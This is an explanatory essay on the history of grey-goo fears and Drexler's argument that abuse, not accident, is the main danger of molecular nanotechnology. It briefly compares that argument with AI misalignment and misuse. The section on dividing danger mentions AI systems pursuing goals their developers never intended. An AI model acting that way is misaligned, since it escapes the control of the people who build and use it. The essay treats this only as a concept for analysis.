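# Accident and abuse in nanotechnology risk, compared with AI misalignment and misuse

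## Molecular nanotechnology and the fear of runaway replicators

Molecular nanotechnology, which its advocates also call molecular manufacturing, is a proposed way of building products with machines that place molecules one by one under program control. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the idea to general readers in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The book also spread the fear, soon known as grey goo, that self-copying machines might escape and consume the living world. From 1990, Drexler and other leading advocates argued that engineers could avoid such an accident and that deliberate abuse of the technology was the greater danger. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers later drew what looks like much the same distinction between misuse by people and misalignment of the AI system itself.

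### What Drexler proposed

The idea dates from the mid-1970s, when Drexler was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Keiper (2003) recounts in *The Nanotechnology Revolution* that Drexler first thought of making computers out of DNA, then asked why the molecular machinery of living cells should not build other things to order. He published a first journal article in 1981 and *Engines* in 1986. He also co-founded the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that promotes the technology and debate about its dangers. The institute says he is no longer associated with it.

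Manufacturing, from flint tools to silicon chips, has handled atoms in large groups. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the twentieth-anniversary edition of his book, Drexler (2006) calls this "bulk technology" and contrasts it with a "molecular technology" that would handle atoms and molecules individually.

A machine called the assembler would do the handling. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's 1986 description at length. Drexler pictured a box of about a million atoms with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A reader behind the box takes instructions from a tape, much as early computers read punched paper, and turns them into arm movements and tool changes. Conveyors bring in fuel and small groups of atoms. The arm moves each group to its place on the workpiece, and a chemical reaction bonds it on contact. Drexler estimated the speed at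 about a million atoms a second, because a fast enzyme processes almost that many molecules in the same time.

He wrote that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist", and Freitas and Merkle point out that the phrase "universal assembler" appears in *Engines* only as a section heading.

Very little of what is now called nanotechnology involves molecular manufacturing or self-replicating machines. Keiper describes the mainstream field as materials science: some substances acquire useful properties when ground down to particles a few billionths of a metre across, and manufacturers put these particles into sunscreen, stain-resistant clothing and tennis equipment. According to Drexler, researchers who already worked on particles, coatings and thin fibres found that interest in their work multiplied once they relabelled it as nanotechnology, and the organisers of the US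 National Nanotechnology Initiative, launched in 2001, kept molecular manufacturing out of it. Drexler is not a neutral source, but Keiper, an outside journalist, reports the same double meaning and the same hostility between the camps. The particles in sunscreen may or may not be toxic, but they do not follow instructions or copy themselves, so the fear of runaway replicators does not apply to them.

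### Why self-copying entered the proposal

A single assembler, though fast by the standards of chemistry, would be far too slow for a factory. Phoenix (2003) writes in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that one machine placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build a gram of product. Phoenix and Drexler (2004) put the output of one molecular fabricator at about a nanogram (a billionth of a gram) a year. The two figures roughly agree, since a million atoms a second is about 3 × 10¹³ atoms a year, and that many carbon atoms weigh a little over half a nanogram.

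If each fabricator makes about a nanogram of product a year, a manufacturer needs about 10¹², or a trillion, of them to make a kilogram a year. Nobody could assemble a trillion molecular machines one at a time. If each machine can build another, the difficulty nearly disappears, because the number doubles each round and one machine becomes 2⁴⁰, or roughly 1.1 trillion, after 40 rounds.

In 1986 Drexler estimated that a complete self-copying system, with several arms, tape readers, chemical processors and a simple computer, would have fewer than 150 million atoms. He assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms a second, the system would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as fast as a bacterium under good conditions. One machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also made copies, the number of machines would double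 36 times in those ten hours, to more than 68 billion. Forty doublings would take about eleven hours.

The same arithmetic applies to the more ambitious targets of *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the subject, lists one target as assembling one-kilogram objects in under 10,000 seconds, a little less than three hours, with devices that each perform more than a million operations a second. If each operation adds one carbon atom, about five thousand trillion devices would have to work at once. A population of one trillion replicators would reach that number after only about a dozen more doublings.

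A replicator is a machine that makes copies of itself, and some replicators would be much more independent than others. The one Drexler described in 1986 floats in a bottle of prepared chemicals. It needs materials, energy and a tape of instructions, and it stops when any of them runs out. A free-range replicator would find what it needs in the open environment and carry its own instructions, as a bacterium does. The case for self-copying doesn't require the free-range kind, because a manufacturer who wants a trillion fabricators can supply what they need.

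By 1992 Drexler had dropped the small floating machine altogether. He wrote in 2006 that further study had shown it "would be needlessly complex and inefficient". He proposed instead the nanofactory, a desktop-sized factory whose molecular machines are fixed in place and depend on supplied feedstock and instructions. He expected a ten-kilogram nanofactory to produce ten kilograms of goods within hours. Phoenix set out to show that a nanofactory made of many small fabricators could build a second nanofactory, so the number of factories could still double repeatedly, though each would need a supply of feedstock.

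### How the technology stands in 2026

Keiper observed in 2003 that nobody knew how to make an assembler. As far as published work to mid-2026 shows, nobody has made one since. But chemists working with a few atoms at a time can now carry out the kind of operation an assembler would have to perform.

The most advanced results come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a very sharp metal needle over a surface and maps it with a tiny electric current. The company's researchers reversed this arrangement by moving a flat-faced silicon chip over tall molecules, which serve both as needles to image the chip and as tools to alter it.

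Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this set-up to place carbon on silicon two atoms at a time, at 4 kelvin (about −269 °C). They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip with voltage pulses, leaving two reactive sites. They then stripped a protective iodine atom from one of the tool molecules to expose the pair of carbon atoms at its tip, lined the tip up with the two sites, and set the voltage to zero. The transfer itself was purely mechanical. They repeatedly brought the surfaces together and drew them apart, going 50 picometres deeper each time (less than half the length of the carbon pair) and taking an image after each attempt, until the image showed that the carbon had moved from the tool to the chip. Each transfer used up its tool molecule, so they moved the chip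 over a fresh one for the next pair.

In this way they drew an X of nine carbon pairs. They also placed a second pair on top of a first to form a chain of four carbon atoms. The first placement succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The last step of a more crowded pattern, with two such chains side by side, succeeded in 27 of 32 attempts, or 84 per cent.

On bare silicon, the original molecule was unreliable. It left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom instead. In a companion preprint, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) replaced the germanium atom at the head of the molecule with carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and in all 100 at 77 kelvin. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, the researchers could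 pick it off.

In 1986 Drexler allowed a billion atoms for one replicator, whereas the X has 18. If each step succeeded 93 per cent of the time, fewer than one in a thousand attempts would complete a hundred steps without a fault, so building anything larger would require finding and fixing errors along the way. Even sympathetic writers accept that the experiments fall far short of Drexler's machine. Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival, depends on molecular repair for much of that hope, yet Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay written for its supporters, acknowledges that the experiments "do not constitute a molecular assembler". Its list of what is missing includes reloadable tools, automation, many tools working in parallel and useful three-dimensional products. No one has yet independently replicated the experiments, and Freitas and Merkle, long-standing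 advocates of molecular assemblers, co-wrote both preprints.

The results bear on an old dispute about whether the proposal was possible. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told a congressional subcommittee in 1999 that Drexler's version of nanotechnology was "just a dream". He held that a molecular tool would have fingers too fat to control every atom in a reaction and too sticky to let go of what it carried. The Ottawa tools usually do let go at a chosen spot. That supports Drexler on the chemistry of single steps in a vacuum and extreme cold, but it leaves open whether anyone can build a working assembler from such steps. The dispute over how molecular nanotechnology might go wrong has therefore always concerned a hypothetical machine.

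### Grey goo

Writers had imagined self-copying machines that crowd out living things long before Drexler; Freitas and Merkle trace the fear back to the 1910s. *Engines* explained how such machines could work and how fast they could multiply. Drexler calculated that replicators in a bottle of chemicals would together weigh a ton in less than a day, although the chemicals would run out well before then. Chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction", considers replicators that are not confined to a bottle.

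A replicator as tough as a machine that eats ordinary organic matter and drifts on the wind could feed on the whole biosphere. Drexler wrote that it could outcompete natural bacteria and reduce living things to dust within days, too quickly for anyone unprepared to respond. A mass of such replicators need not be gray or gooey, he noted, but the name "gray goo" was meant to convey that something could outcompete life and still be of no interest or worth. He concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents" with replicating assemblers.

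The runaway scenario requires more than exponential growth. The replicator has to be free-range, meaning that it lives on what it finds, carries its own instructions, survives outdoors and spreads unaided. It also has to come into being without anyone wanting the result. Drexler presented this in 1986 as a possibility, but popular retellings treated it as inevitable. Twenty years later he complained that films and video games had turned his assemblers into bug-like "nanobots" bound to run amok. He blamed a misreading of *Engines*, where he had also explained that sensibly designed replicators would need specially prepared materials. The complaint is fair in that he had not called the outcome inevitable, but the warning was his, and he began to revise it in 1990.

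### Two ways of dividing danger

That revision rests on a distinction between accident and abuse. In the nanotechnology debate, an accident is unintended harm from a device built or used for peaceful ends, while abuse is the deliberate use of the technology to harm or dominate people. An industrial replicator's escape from its vat would be an accident, but an army's deliberate release of the same replicator would be abuse, even if the damage were identical.

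AI researchers use a similar pair of terms, though they dispute the exact definitions. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals or acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm.

Abuse of nanotechnology and misuse of AI both require someone who intends harm, while accident and misalignment do not. But a replicator that eats a forest is carrying out its one instruction in the wrong place, whereas a misaligned AI system may be pursuing a goal that no one gave it. The two pairs of terms may therefore not divide danger in the same way.

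## The argument that replicators would not run wild by accident

In a 1990 afterword, Drexler began to revise his warning, calling the treatment of runaway accidents in *Engines* misleading. He gave his reasons at length in *Unbounding the Future*, a popular 1991 book he wrote with Christine Peterson, co-founder of the Foresight Institute, and Gayle Pergamit. Its twelfth chapter deals with safety, and the Foresight Institute has put the text online.

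Drexler and his co-authors expected ordinary accidents, such as chemical spills and botched medical treatments, to become smaller and rarer as control over materials improved. They treated the escape of self-copying machines separately, as an "extraordinary accident", and held that "with a little care" people could avoid it completely. Drexler, Merkle and Phoenix restated the case several times up to 2004. Its parts fit together as follows:

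1. To multiply in the wild, a machine would have to digest whatever materials it found, move about, survive outdoors and carry a full description of itself.
2. Manufacturing requires none of these abilities.
3. Machines fail by accident, but they do not gain complex new abilities by accident.
4. Nobody profits from building the abilities in on purpose.

If all four claims are true, a runaway replicator could come only from someone who set out to build one, which would take some effort and bring little reward. Some of the claims are stronger than others.

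### The abilities a wild replicator would need

The fullest list of what grey goo would need comes from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research and advocacy group where Phoenix was director of research. Freitas and Merkle reprint it. Each tiny machine would have to combine five abilities. It would need mobility to reach fresh material, a thin shell to keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light, and control, meaning a complete set of blueprints and a computer to read them, which takes up a good deal of room even at the molecular scale. It would also need metabolism to break random chemicals down into simple feedstock, and fabrication to turn the feedstock into more machines. The small fabricators in a nanofactory have only fabrication.

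Many bacteria manage all five, so the combination is physically possible, as Drexler accepts. The difficulty is the chemistry. Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, pointed out at the first Foresight conference that bacteria have to make all twenty amino acids and many other compounds, using elaborate sets of specialized enzymes.

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated that a basic self-sufficient assembler, with two robot arms and a simple computer, would need at least 70 million atoms. He found it hard to imagine that a machine able to digest every kind of living matter could be much simpler. Even a machine twice that size would be no larger than the replicator Drexler had pictured floating in a bottle in 1986. The work of designing such a machine might stop someone from making it,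 though its size alone would not.

A replicator could run wild without eating everything, however. Freitas thought that the highest near-term risk might come from simple machines that feed on one uniform, energy-rich material that also carries them from place to place. His main example was tyre rubber and the tar that binds road asphalt. He put the world's road asphalt at about 3 × 10¹³ kilograms, equal to 0.6 per cent of the mass of all living things, and also listed textiles, electrical insulation and paper money. Such a machine would need far less chemistry than a bacterium, so the claim that wild replication demands an elaborate metabolism does not rule it out. It would not turn the biosphere to dust, but it could do a great deal of damage.

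### What a factory can do without

The argument that manufacturers have no use for these abilities is mostly that they would add expense and complexity. Drexler and his co-authors asked which would be simpler to build with present technology, a car that runs on petrol or one that forages for fuel in the forest. The foraging car would be very hard to design, would cost more to make and would have more parts to break down. Merkle made the same argument about factories. Bacteria live in a hostile, changing world, where being able to adapt is worth almost any sacrifice. A machine in a factory receives every part it needs, so being able to make those parts from scratch would only use up time and energy and produce more waste.

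*Unbounding the Future* therefore proposes a rule that designers should make no replicator able to run on a chemical that is plentiful in nature. An industrial replicator would float in a tank of specially selected chemicals, and the book considers its escape as absurd as a car going wild and refuelling itself from tree sap.

The rule as worded covers only natural compounds. Rubber, polyester and wire insulation are manufactured and abundant outdoors, so a replicator that complied with the rule could still find raw material outside its tank. A safer rule would exclude any compound that is plentiful outdoors, whether natural or manufactured.

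By then, proposals for nanofactories had begun to replace proposals for replicators in a tank. In June 2004 Phoenix and Drexler published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in the journal *Nanotechnology*, and the Foresight Institute announced it to the press in *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). According to the announcement, the machines inside a nanofactory would do the work of conveyor belts and assembly robots, and one removed from the factory would be as inert as a light bulb removed from its socket.

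A nanofactory can still make another nanofactory. Phoenix and Drexler called a system "autoproductive" if it can produce another like itself when people supply the materials and the control, and "self-replicating" only if it copies itself unaided. The distinction affects which machines could escape, but not how fast they could multiply. Freitas and Merkle note that the desktop factory in *Nanosystems*, which would weigh about a kilogram, could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all of its own parts. At that rate, one factory would grow to a mass equal to all life on Earth in 52 doublings, or a little over two days. But people would have to supply all the material, and the growth would end if they stopped.

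The nanofactory is therefore safe because it depends on people to supply it, and people might automate the deliveries. Freitas and Merkle quote Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", in which a network of automatic factories keeps running after a war. Its search teams strip the planet of minerals while the survivors look for a way to tell it that the war is over. None of the machinery needs to be microscopic. The story is fiction, and a desktop factory has no use for search teams, but machines that supply one another could gather raw materials together even if none of them could do so alone.

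Drexler and his co-authors also saw advantages in cheap, abundant feedstock. They imagined a factory that would use little but solar power and molecules from the air, and machines built in such factories that would clean up pollution outdoors. Neither would be a free-range replicator, because the factory could not move around and the cleaning machines could not copy themselves. But together the two would have nearly all the abilities on the list. The claim that manufacturing needs none of these abilities is therefore too strong, although no product seems to need all of them at once.

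### Whether a fault could combine them

An accident could still happen if a fault gave one machine all the missing abilities. *Unbounding the Future* argues that "crashes and explosions occur in machinery by accident, but complex new capabilities don't." This is surely right for ordinary machines. A corroded car may catch fire, but it will not start to digest sap, because digestion would require many new parts that fit together, and a fault usually damages an existing part.

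Living things are the obvious exception, since their ancestors acquired all of these abilities through copying errors. The errors had to pass from parent to offspring, enough of them had to leave the offspring working, and better foragers had to outbreed worse ones over a great many generations. A replicator with its own tape of instructions could also pass on errors. The 1986 machine, which copied itself in a thousand seconds, would go through more than 30,000 generations in a year if somebody kept the tank supplied and removed the surplus copies.

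Designers could ensure that a copying error never produces a working replicator. The Foresight Guidelines, a code of practice that Freitas, Merkle and others drafted in 1999 and 2000, say designers should encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it. A single wrong letter in a suitably encrypted blueprint turns the decoded text into nonsense, so the copy doesn't work at all. This leaves natural selection no working variants to act on, whereas a wrong letter in a gene usually alters only one component. Phoenix and Drexler relied on the same idea when they wrote that manufacturing systems need have no ability to "undergo incremental mutation". The Foresight Guidelines also suggest machines that receive their instructions by broadcast and machines that need an artificial "vitamin" found nowhere in nature.

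These measures would probably stop accidental evolution in any system that used them. But the guidelines are not binding, and under them evolution within a self-replicating manufacturing system is only "discouraged". The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had warned in 1972 that self-reproducing machines could be "a rapid road to ecological disaster", still thought the guidelines perhaps "a bit too cautious". He said people could relax them with experience, as biologists had relaxed their rules on recombinant DNA.

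Freitas called a life-eating replicator "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", but he described one way it nearly could. Researchers, he wrote, might try to create general-purpose artificial life, perhaps with genetic algorithms, which breed designs by random variation and selection. They would want evolution to happen but would not choose what evolved. If the result escaped and did harm, most people would call that an accident, and the complex new ability would have come from variation and selection after all. Freitas took this possibility seriously enough to propose an immediate international moratorium on building autonomous foraging replicators, though he exempted software simulations, which he considered essential preparation.

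### Dynamite in the house

Drexler and his co-authors also considered a machine that has every dangerous ability from the start. They named the case after an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* that featured runaway "nanites". In it, someone designs omnivorous replicators the size of bacteria and builds in a few safeguards, perhaps a clock that shuts them off after a time. The clock fails, or a replicator builds a copy with a defective clock, and the copies spread.

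They compared this to wiring a house with dynamite and relying on a safety catch to protect the trigger. They allowed that one could call the explosion an accident, but said the problem would be the dynamite and not the catch. Engineers would do well to leave out the hazard rather than rely on a catch, especially in machines that multiply. If one copy in a billion had a defective clock, a population of a trillion would contain about a thousand defective machines, and a single one might be enough to start runaway replication.

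The comparison is weaker evidence that a runaway could not happen by accident. Earlier in the same chapter, the authors make the usual distinction between accidental and deliberate harm. By that distinction, the owner of the dynamited house had an accident, however foolish he was, because he did not want it to blow up. Yet the authors go on to say that any effort to build such a replicator should be seen "not as a use of nanotechnology, but as an abuse". If every machine capable of running wild counts as an abuse, then no runaway can count as an accident, and the claim that accidents will not happen becomes true by definition, though the machines are no less dangerous.

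The same thing happens in the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's statement. The group maintains that molecular manufacturing carries "absolutely no risk of creating gray goo by accident at any point". It then updates Drexler's 1986 warning about accidents to "We cannot afford criminally irresponsible misuse of powerful technologies." But irresponsible people are just the ones who would let something escape by accident. The group lists hobbyists among the possible sources of a release and compares them to the people who spread computer viruses. Freitas and Merkle describe a virus writer who kept his main computer off the internet so that nothing could escape, "even by accident". His precaution makes sense only because a program written on purpose can still escape by accident.

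The argument conflates whether somebody would build a free-range replicator by accident with whether somebody who built one on purpose might lose control of it. Drexler and his colleagues have a strong case that nobody would build one by accident. They have almost no case that a deliberate builder would keep control of it, except that sensible people would not build one.

### Who might want one

The argument therefore depends more heavily on the claim that people have little incentive to build a replicator that could run wild. Drexler and his co-authors called that incentive "negligible, even from a military perspective". Phoenix and Drexler added in 2004 that other weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology agrees that grey goo has essentially no commercial or military value, but thinks it could have some use in blackmail,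 since cleaning up even one outbreak would be expensive. A blackmailer may well hope never to release the replicator, and if it escaped anyway, neither "accident" nor "abuse" would describe the result very well.

There is also a peaceful reason to design a free-range replicator. The notes to Drexler's own book, *Engines of Creation*, describe a way of settling other solar systems with very small cargoes. Lasers would push a thin sail towards another star at close to the speed of light. On the way, machines aboard would rebuild the sail into a long accelerator. As it passed the star, the accelerator would fire a shell with about a cubic micron of cargo backwards, fast enough to leave the shell almost at rest. The shell would lose the rest of its speed in the atmosphere of a planet like Mars or Venus. An assembler and a tiny computer inside would then copy themselves using local sunlight, carbon,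 hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, until there were enough machines to build a receiver and wait for instructions from home. Nobody would need to release such a replicator on Earth, but its builders would presumably want to test it before sending it off.

An argument from incentives can support predictions about most firms and armies, but it can't rule out an exception, and one may be enough when the machine copies itself. Freitas and Merkle concede that free-range replicators may be "undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary" but that somebody may build them anyway. Phoenix and Drexler wrote that governments could and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine, which suggests they thought somebody might be tempted to build one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has similarly doubted that developers would follow the safe designs in practice.

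### How fast a runaway could spread

Freitas made the first systematic attempt to calculate what an escaped replicator could do. He began with his 70-million-atom machine, which weighs about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and assumed that it copies itself in 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. He put the mass of all living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. About 23 per cent of that is carbon, enough for some 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of diamond-like machines. If every new part goes to work the moment it is ready, the population grows as

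M = M₀ e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass, t the elapsed time and τ the copying time. The time to reach a mass M is then τ ln(M/M₀). The logarithm comes to about 76, so the machines would need about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. If each machine has to be complete before it starts work, the population doubles every 100 seconds instead, and the 109 doublings take about three hours.

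This calculation assumes that food is always within reach and that nothing overheats. Freitas then worked through what would slow the machines down.

An accidental release would normally start at one site. Replicators drifting on the wind at about 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the planet from there. Releasing them from a million sites about 20 kilometres apart would cut that to 40 minutes, but somebody would have to arrange those sites, so the fastest versions of the disaster would hardly be accidental.

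A shortage of some elements could also slow replication. The machine designs Freitas consulted were roughly 4 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, while the human body is about 0.2 per cent. Waiting for sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a better design might need less of it.

Waste heat is a tighter limit. Drexler had estimated that building a kilogram of carbon-rich product would release about 100 megajoules. With that much heat, replicators that consumed the biosphere in hours would burn the biomass they fed on. To keep the Earth's surface below the boiling point of water, the last doubling of their total mass alone would have to take about 12 days, which is slower than the "matter of days" in which *Engines* had the biosphere reduced to dust. A design that released a thousandth of the heat could complete the last doubling in as little as 17 minutes, but Freitas knew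 of no such design.

Slower replicators would take longer to detect. Freitas calculated that a population which warmed the planet by only 4 °C, near the threshold for immediate detection in the climate, would take about 20 months to finish consuming the world's biomass. In his table, however, 20 months is the length of the final doubling alone, and he states that the whole heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long, so the total may be more than three years. Plants could replace what very slow replicators ate, unless the replicators removed at least 0.4 to 10 per cent of the world's biomass each year.

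Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined seemed to allow early detection. Grey dust fits that conclusion least well. This was his name for airborne, solar-powered replicators made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen. He calculated that dust particles about half a micron across could copy themselves in 2,750 seconds. If the time they would take to spread on the wind is ignored, one particle could multiply enough to black out the sky in two days. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect the dust at about 1 per cent of that density, three and a half hours before the blackout. Very sensitive dust monitors might detect it at a hundred-millionth of the final mass, which on the same growth curve would give about 14 hours' warning.

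As a defence, Freitas proposed non-replicating robots that carry fine nets. With 88 kilograms of them at each of a million launch sites, they could sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. The sky might already be dark by then, but the dust's growth would have levelled off for lack of light, and he expected the robots to catch up. This assumes that somebody has built the robots and put them in position beforehand.

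Early readers welcomed the figures but did not accept that they settled the matter. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a post to an internet mailing list, thanked Freitas for "providing hard numbers" in a debate too often about generalities, but had "a number of concerns". Another contributor, in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that even if the paper were true in every detail, it would not show that there was a safe path to nanotechnology, since other weapons would come first. Freitas's calculations concern how an outbreak would proceed and have little bearing on whether one would begin.

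### Why Drexler restated the argument in 2004

The argument that replicators would not run wild by accident had been in print for a decade when the fear of such accidents reached its widest audience. In a 2000 essay, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed that humanity "relinquish" dangerous new technologies, including nanotechnology. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, writes that the essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of these groups, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* gave the public a story about murderous swarms. The activists Jeremy Rifkin and Kirkpatrick Sale had also denounced the technology by the time *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, a law review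 article from this period, appeared.

The fear also reached the US Congress. In May 2003 the House of Representatives passed a bill calling for a study of safe nanotechnology, including "self-replicating nanoscale machines". According to Freitas and Merkle, the final law called only for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists could already demonstrate.

In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article for *Times Higher Education*, Drexler (2004) explained why he and Phoenix had taken up the subject again. He said that fear of runaway machines had hampered public debate. It had also led researchers in unrelated fields to deny that molecular manufacturing was possible, because they did not want the fear attached to their own work. Drexler had an interest in calming this fear, since the denials were reducing support for his proposal. But he had made the main points in 1990 and 1991,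 well before the controversy, so he did not invent them to answer it.

The argument had also become stronger. In 1991 Drexler and his co-authors offered a rule for making replicators safely, which a careless engineer could break. In 2004 Phoenix and Drexler described a factory that contains no replicators, so even a careless engineer would have to do a great deal of extra work to turn part of it into grey goo. Drexler called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction".

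Newspapers had trouble reporting this argument. Drexler complained that the *Sydney Morning Herald* had him saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology, then two sentences later warning of a far more serious danger from weapons that do not replicate. Asked what he would do differently, he said he still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks. But he would have picked a less catchy name than grey goo, and suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He would also have started sooner to describe the desktop factory, a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet that, like a printer, cannot move on its own.

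In 1991 he and his co-authors wrote that the chief danger was abuse. In 2004 he described the remaining danger more broadly, as the consequences, "both intended and unintended", of what people choose to do with powerful technologies in a world of economic and strategic competition.

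## The argument that deliberate abuse is the greater danger

About halfway through its safety chapter, *Unbounding the Future* says that the chief danger "isn't accidents, but abuse", and the rest of the chapter is much more pessimistic. Drexler and his co-authors had begun the chapter by asking whether fallible people of goodwill could use nanotechnology in a way that reduces harm, and answered with a clear yes. For military uses, they asked only whether people could somehow keep the peace, and answered with "an apprehensive maybe". They gave no probability for either danger, and part of the case for ranking abuse first comes from later work by Drexler, Phoenix and Freitas.

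### Why weapons looked worse than accidents

A nanofactory would need only new instructions to start making weapons, without the retooling that a car plant needs before it can make tanks. Drexler and his co-authors therefore expected that a country with a working weapons prototype could go to mass production "in a matter of days". Drexler's much later estimates suggest that a shortage of factories would not delay it for long. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), he estimated that a nanofactory about a metre across could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling. At that rate, leaving aside assembly time, one factory could become a thousand in under three hours. An arms race would be unstable under those conditions, since rivals might notice nothing until the weapons were ready.

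The weapons would not have to copy themselves, because the factories would make them in large numbers. A designer could leave out the foraging, digestion and on-board blueprints that make a free-range replicator so hard to build. Phoenix and Drexler concluded from this in 2004 that people should consider dangerous systems "in the context of military competition and arms control" (quoted in Freitas, *Molecular Manufacturing*, 2006).

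Most armies would also be better served by an ordinary weapon, which goes where its owner sends it, than by a replicator that eats everything, including the attacker's crops. But Drexler and his co-authors expected that someone might develop programmable "germs" for warfare, some of which might replicate. Their argument therefore counts against the all-consuming replicator but does not rule out weapons that copy themselves more selectively.

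Money would probably go to weapons as well, since states already pay for them. Companies have good reasons to prevent accidents. Freitas argued that firms want to keep their customers' goodwill and avoid expensive lawsuits, so their engineers generally try to design reliable products. He judged accidents with new technologies "less problematic" than abuse. This reasoning is sensible for a faulty product that injures a few buyers, but it applies less well to a military laboratory, which has no customers to lose, or to an accident that would leave no survivors to bring a lawsuit.

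The last step in the argument is that abuse has no simple technical fix. Engineers can prevent a runaway by leaving out the abilities it would need, but an abuser chooses the design and can ignore any rule about it. Drexler and his co-authors expected that preventing major abuse would require regulation, arms control and counterterrorism. Drexler still thought so in 2015, when he spoke to Open Philanthropy's staff, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, molecular manufacturing had no technical safety agenda of the kind that existed for AI. Drexler saw no risk of large unintended physical consequences, because people would have to make dangerous products on purpose. He called ensuring that people build only safe nanofactories mainly "an institutional problem".

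### States, terrorists and lone individuals

In 1991 Drexler and his co-authors worried more about governments than terrorists, and wrote that terrorism was "not an immediate concern". They pointed out that nerve gas is not difficult to make, yet no terrorist had destroyed a city with it or credibly threatened to. Governments, by contrast, had killed people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki and Kurds in Iraq. As long as molecular weapons were harder to make than nerve gas, they thought, small groups were unlikely to be the main problem.

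Part of this evidence was soon out of date. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Small groups were evidently willing to attempt mass killing, although this attack came nowhere near destroying a city.

The authors did not expect the technology to stay difficult. If anyone were free to build anything, they wrote, someone would eventually combine the available devices into a dangerous replicator and release it, perhaps "out of sheer spite". They took some comfort in the idea that smaller abuses would give warning of larger ones, since causes attract protesters before stone-throwers and produce letter bombs before car bombs. That may be true of movements that escalate in public, but a spiteful individual could act without belonging to one.

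Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) did more than the 1991 book to spread the fear of abuse. Joy wrote that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could produce "whole new classes of accidents and abuses", and that individuals or small groups could cause them. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had tended to require large-scale activity. The new technologies would require only knowledge, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Self-replication would amplify the destruction, because one robot could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He added that governments had developed the old weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers".

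Joy warned of both accidents and abuse without ranking them. He thought that attackers could use nanotechnology without killing themselves, by making devices that destroyed only a certain area or a genetically distinct group of people. He also thought that grey goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident". He mentioned *Unbounding the Future* for its promises of cheap solar power and cures for cancer, but he took his account of grey goo from the 1986 book and left out the revised argument about accidents. He found some of Drexler's proposed safeguards naive.

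Joy's timetable was wrong. In 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics had become practical, and Joy concluded that assemblers were quite likely within 20 years. But molecular circuits do not build things, and the 20 years have passed without an assembler. The missed date does not answer his fear about what individuals could do with a mature technology. The 1991 text expressed much the same fear, but did not treat it as pressing while molecular weapons remained harder to make than nerve gas.

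Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that Joy had tunnel vision because he extrapolated the technology and left out how society would respond. They recalled a physicist who predicted in 1940 that a uranium plant the size of a typewriter would power cars. Technical trouble, cost, protest and regulation prevented this. Genetically modified crops had also looked unstoppable until consumers and regulators objected. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when traces of it contaminated other crops.

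Brown and Duguid pointed out that self-replication depends on the surroundings. Even an Australasian seaweed that was spreading along the French coast at the time needed a welcoming niche without predators. Artificial replicators would start out weak and depend on special environments that people could control.

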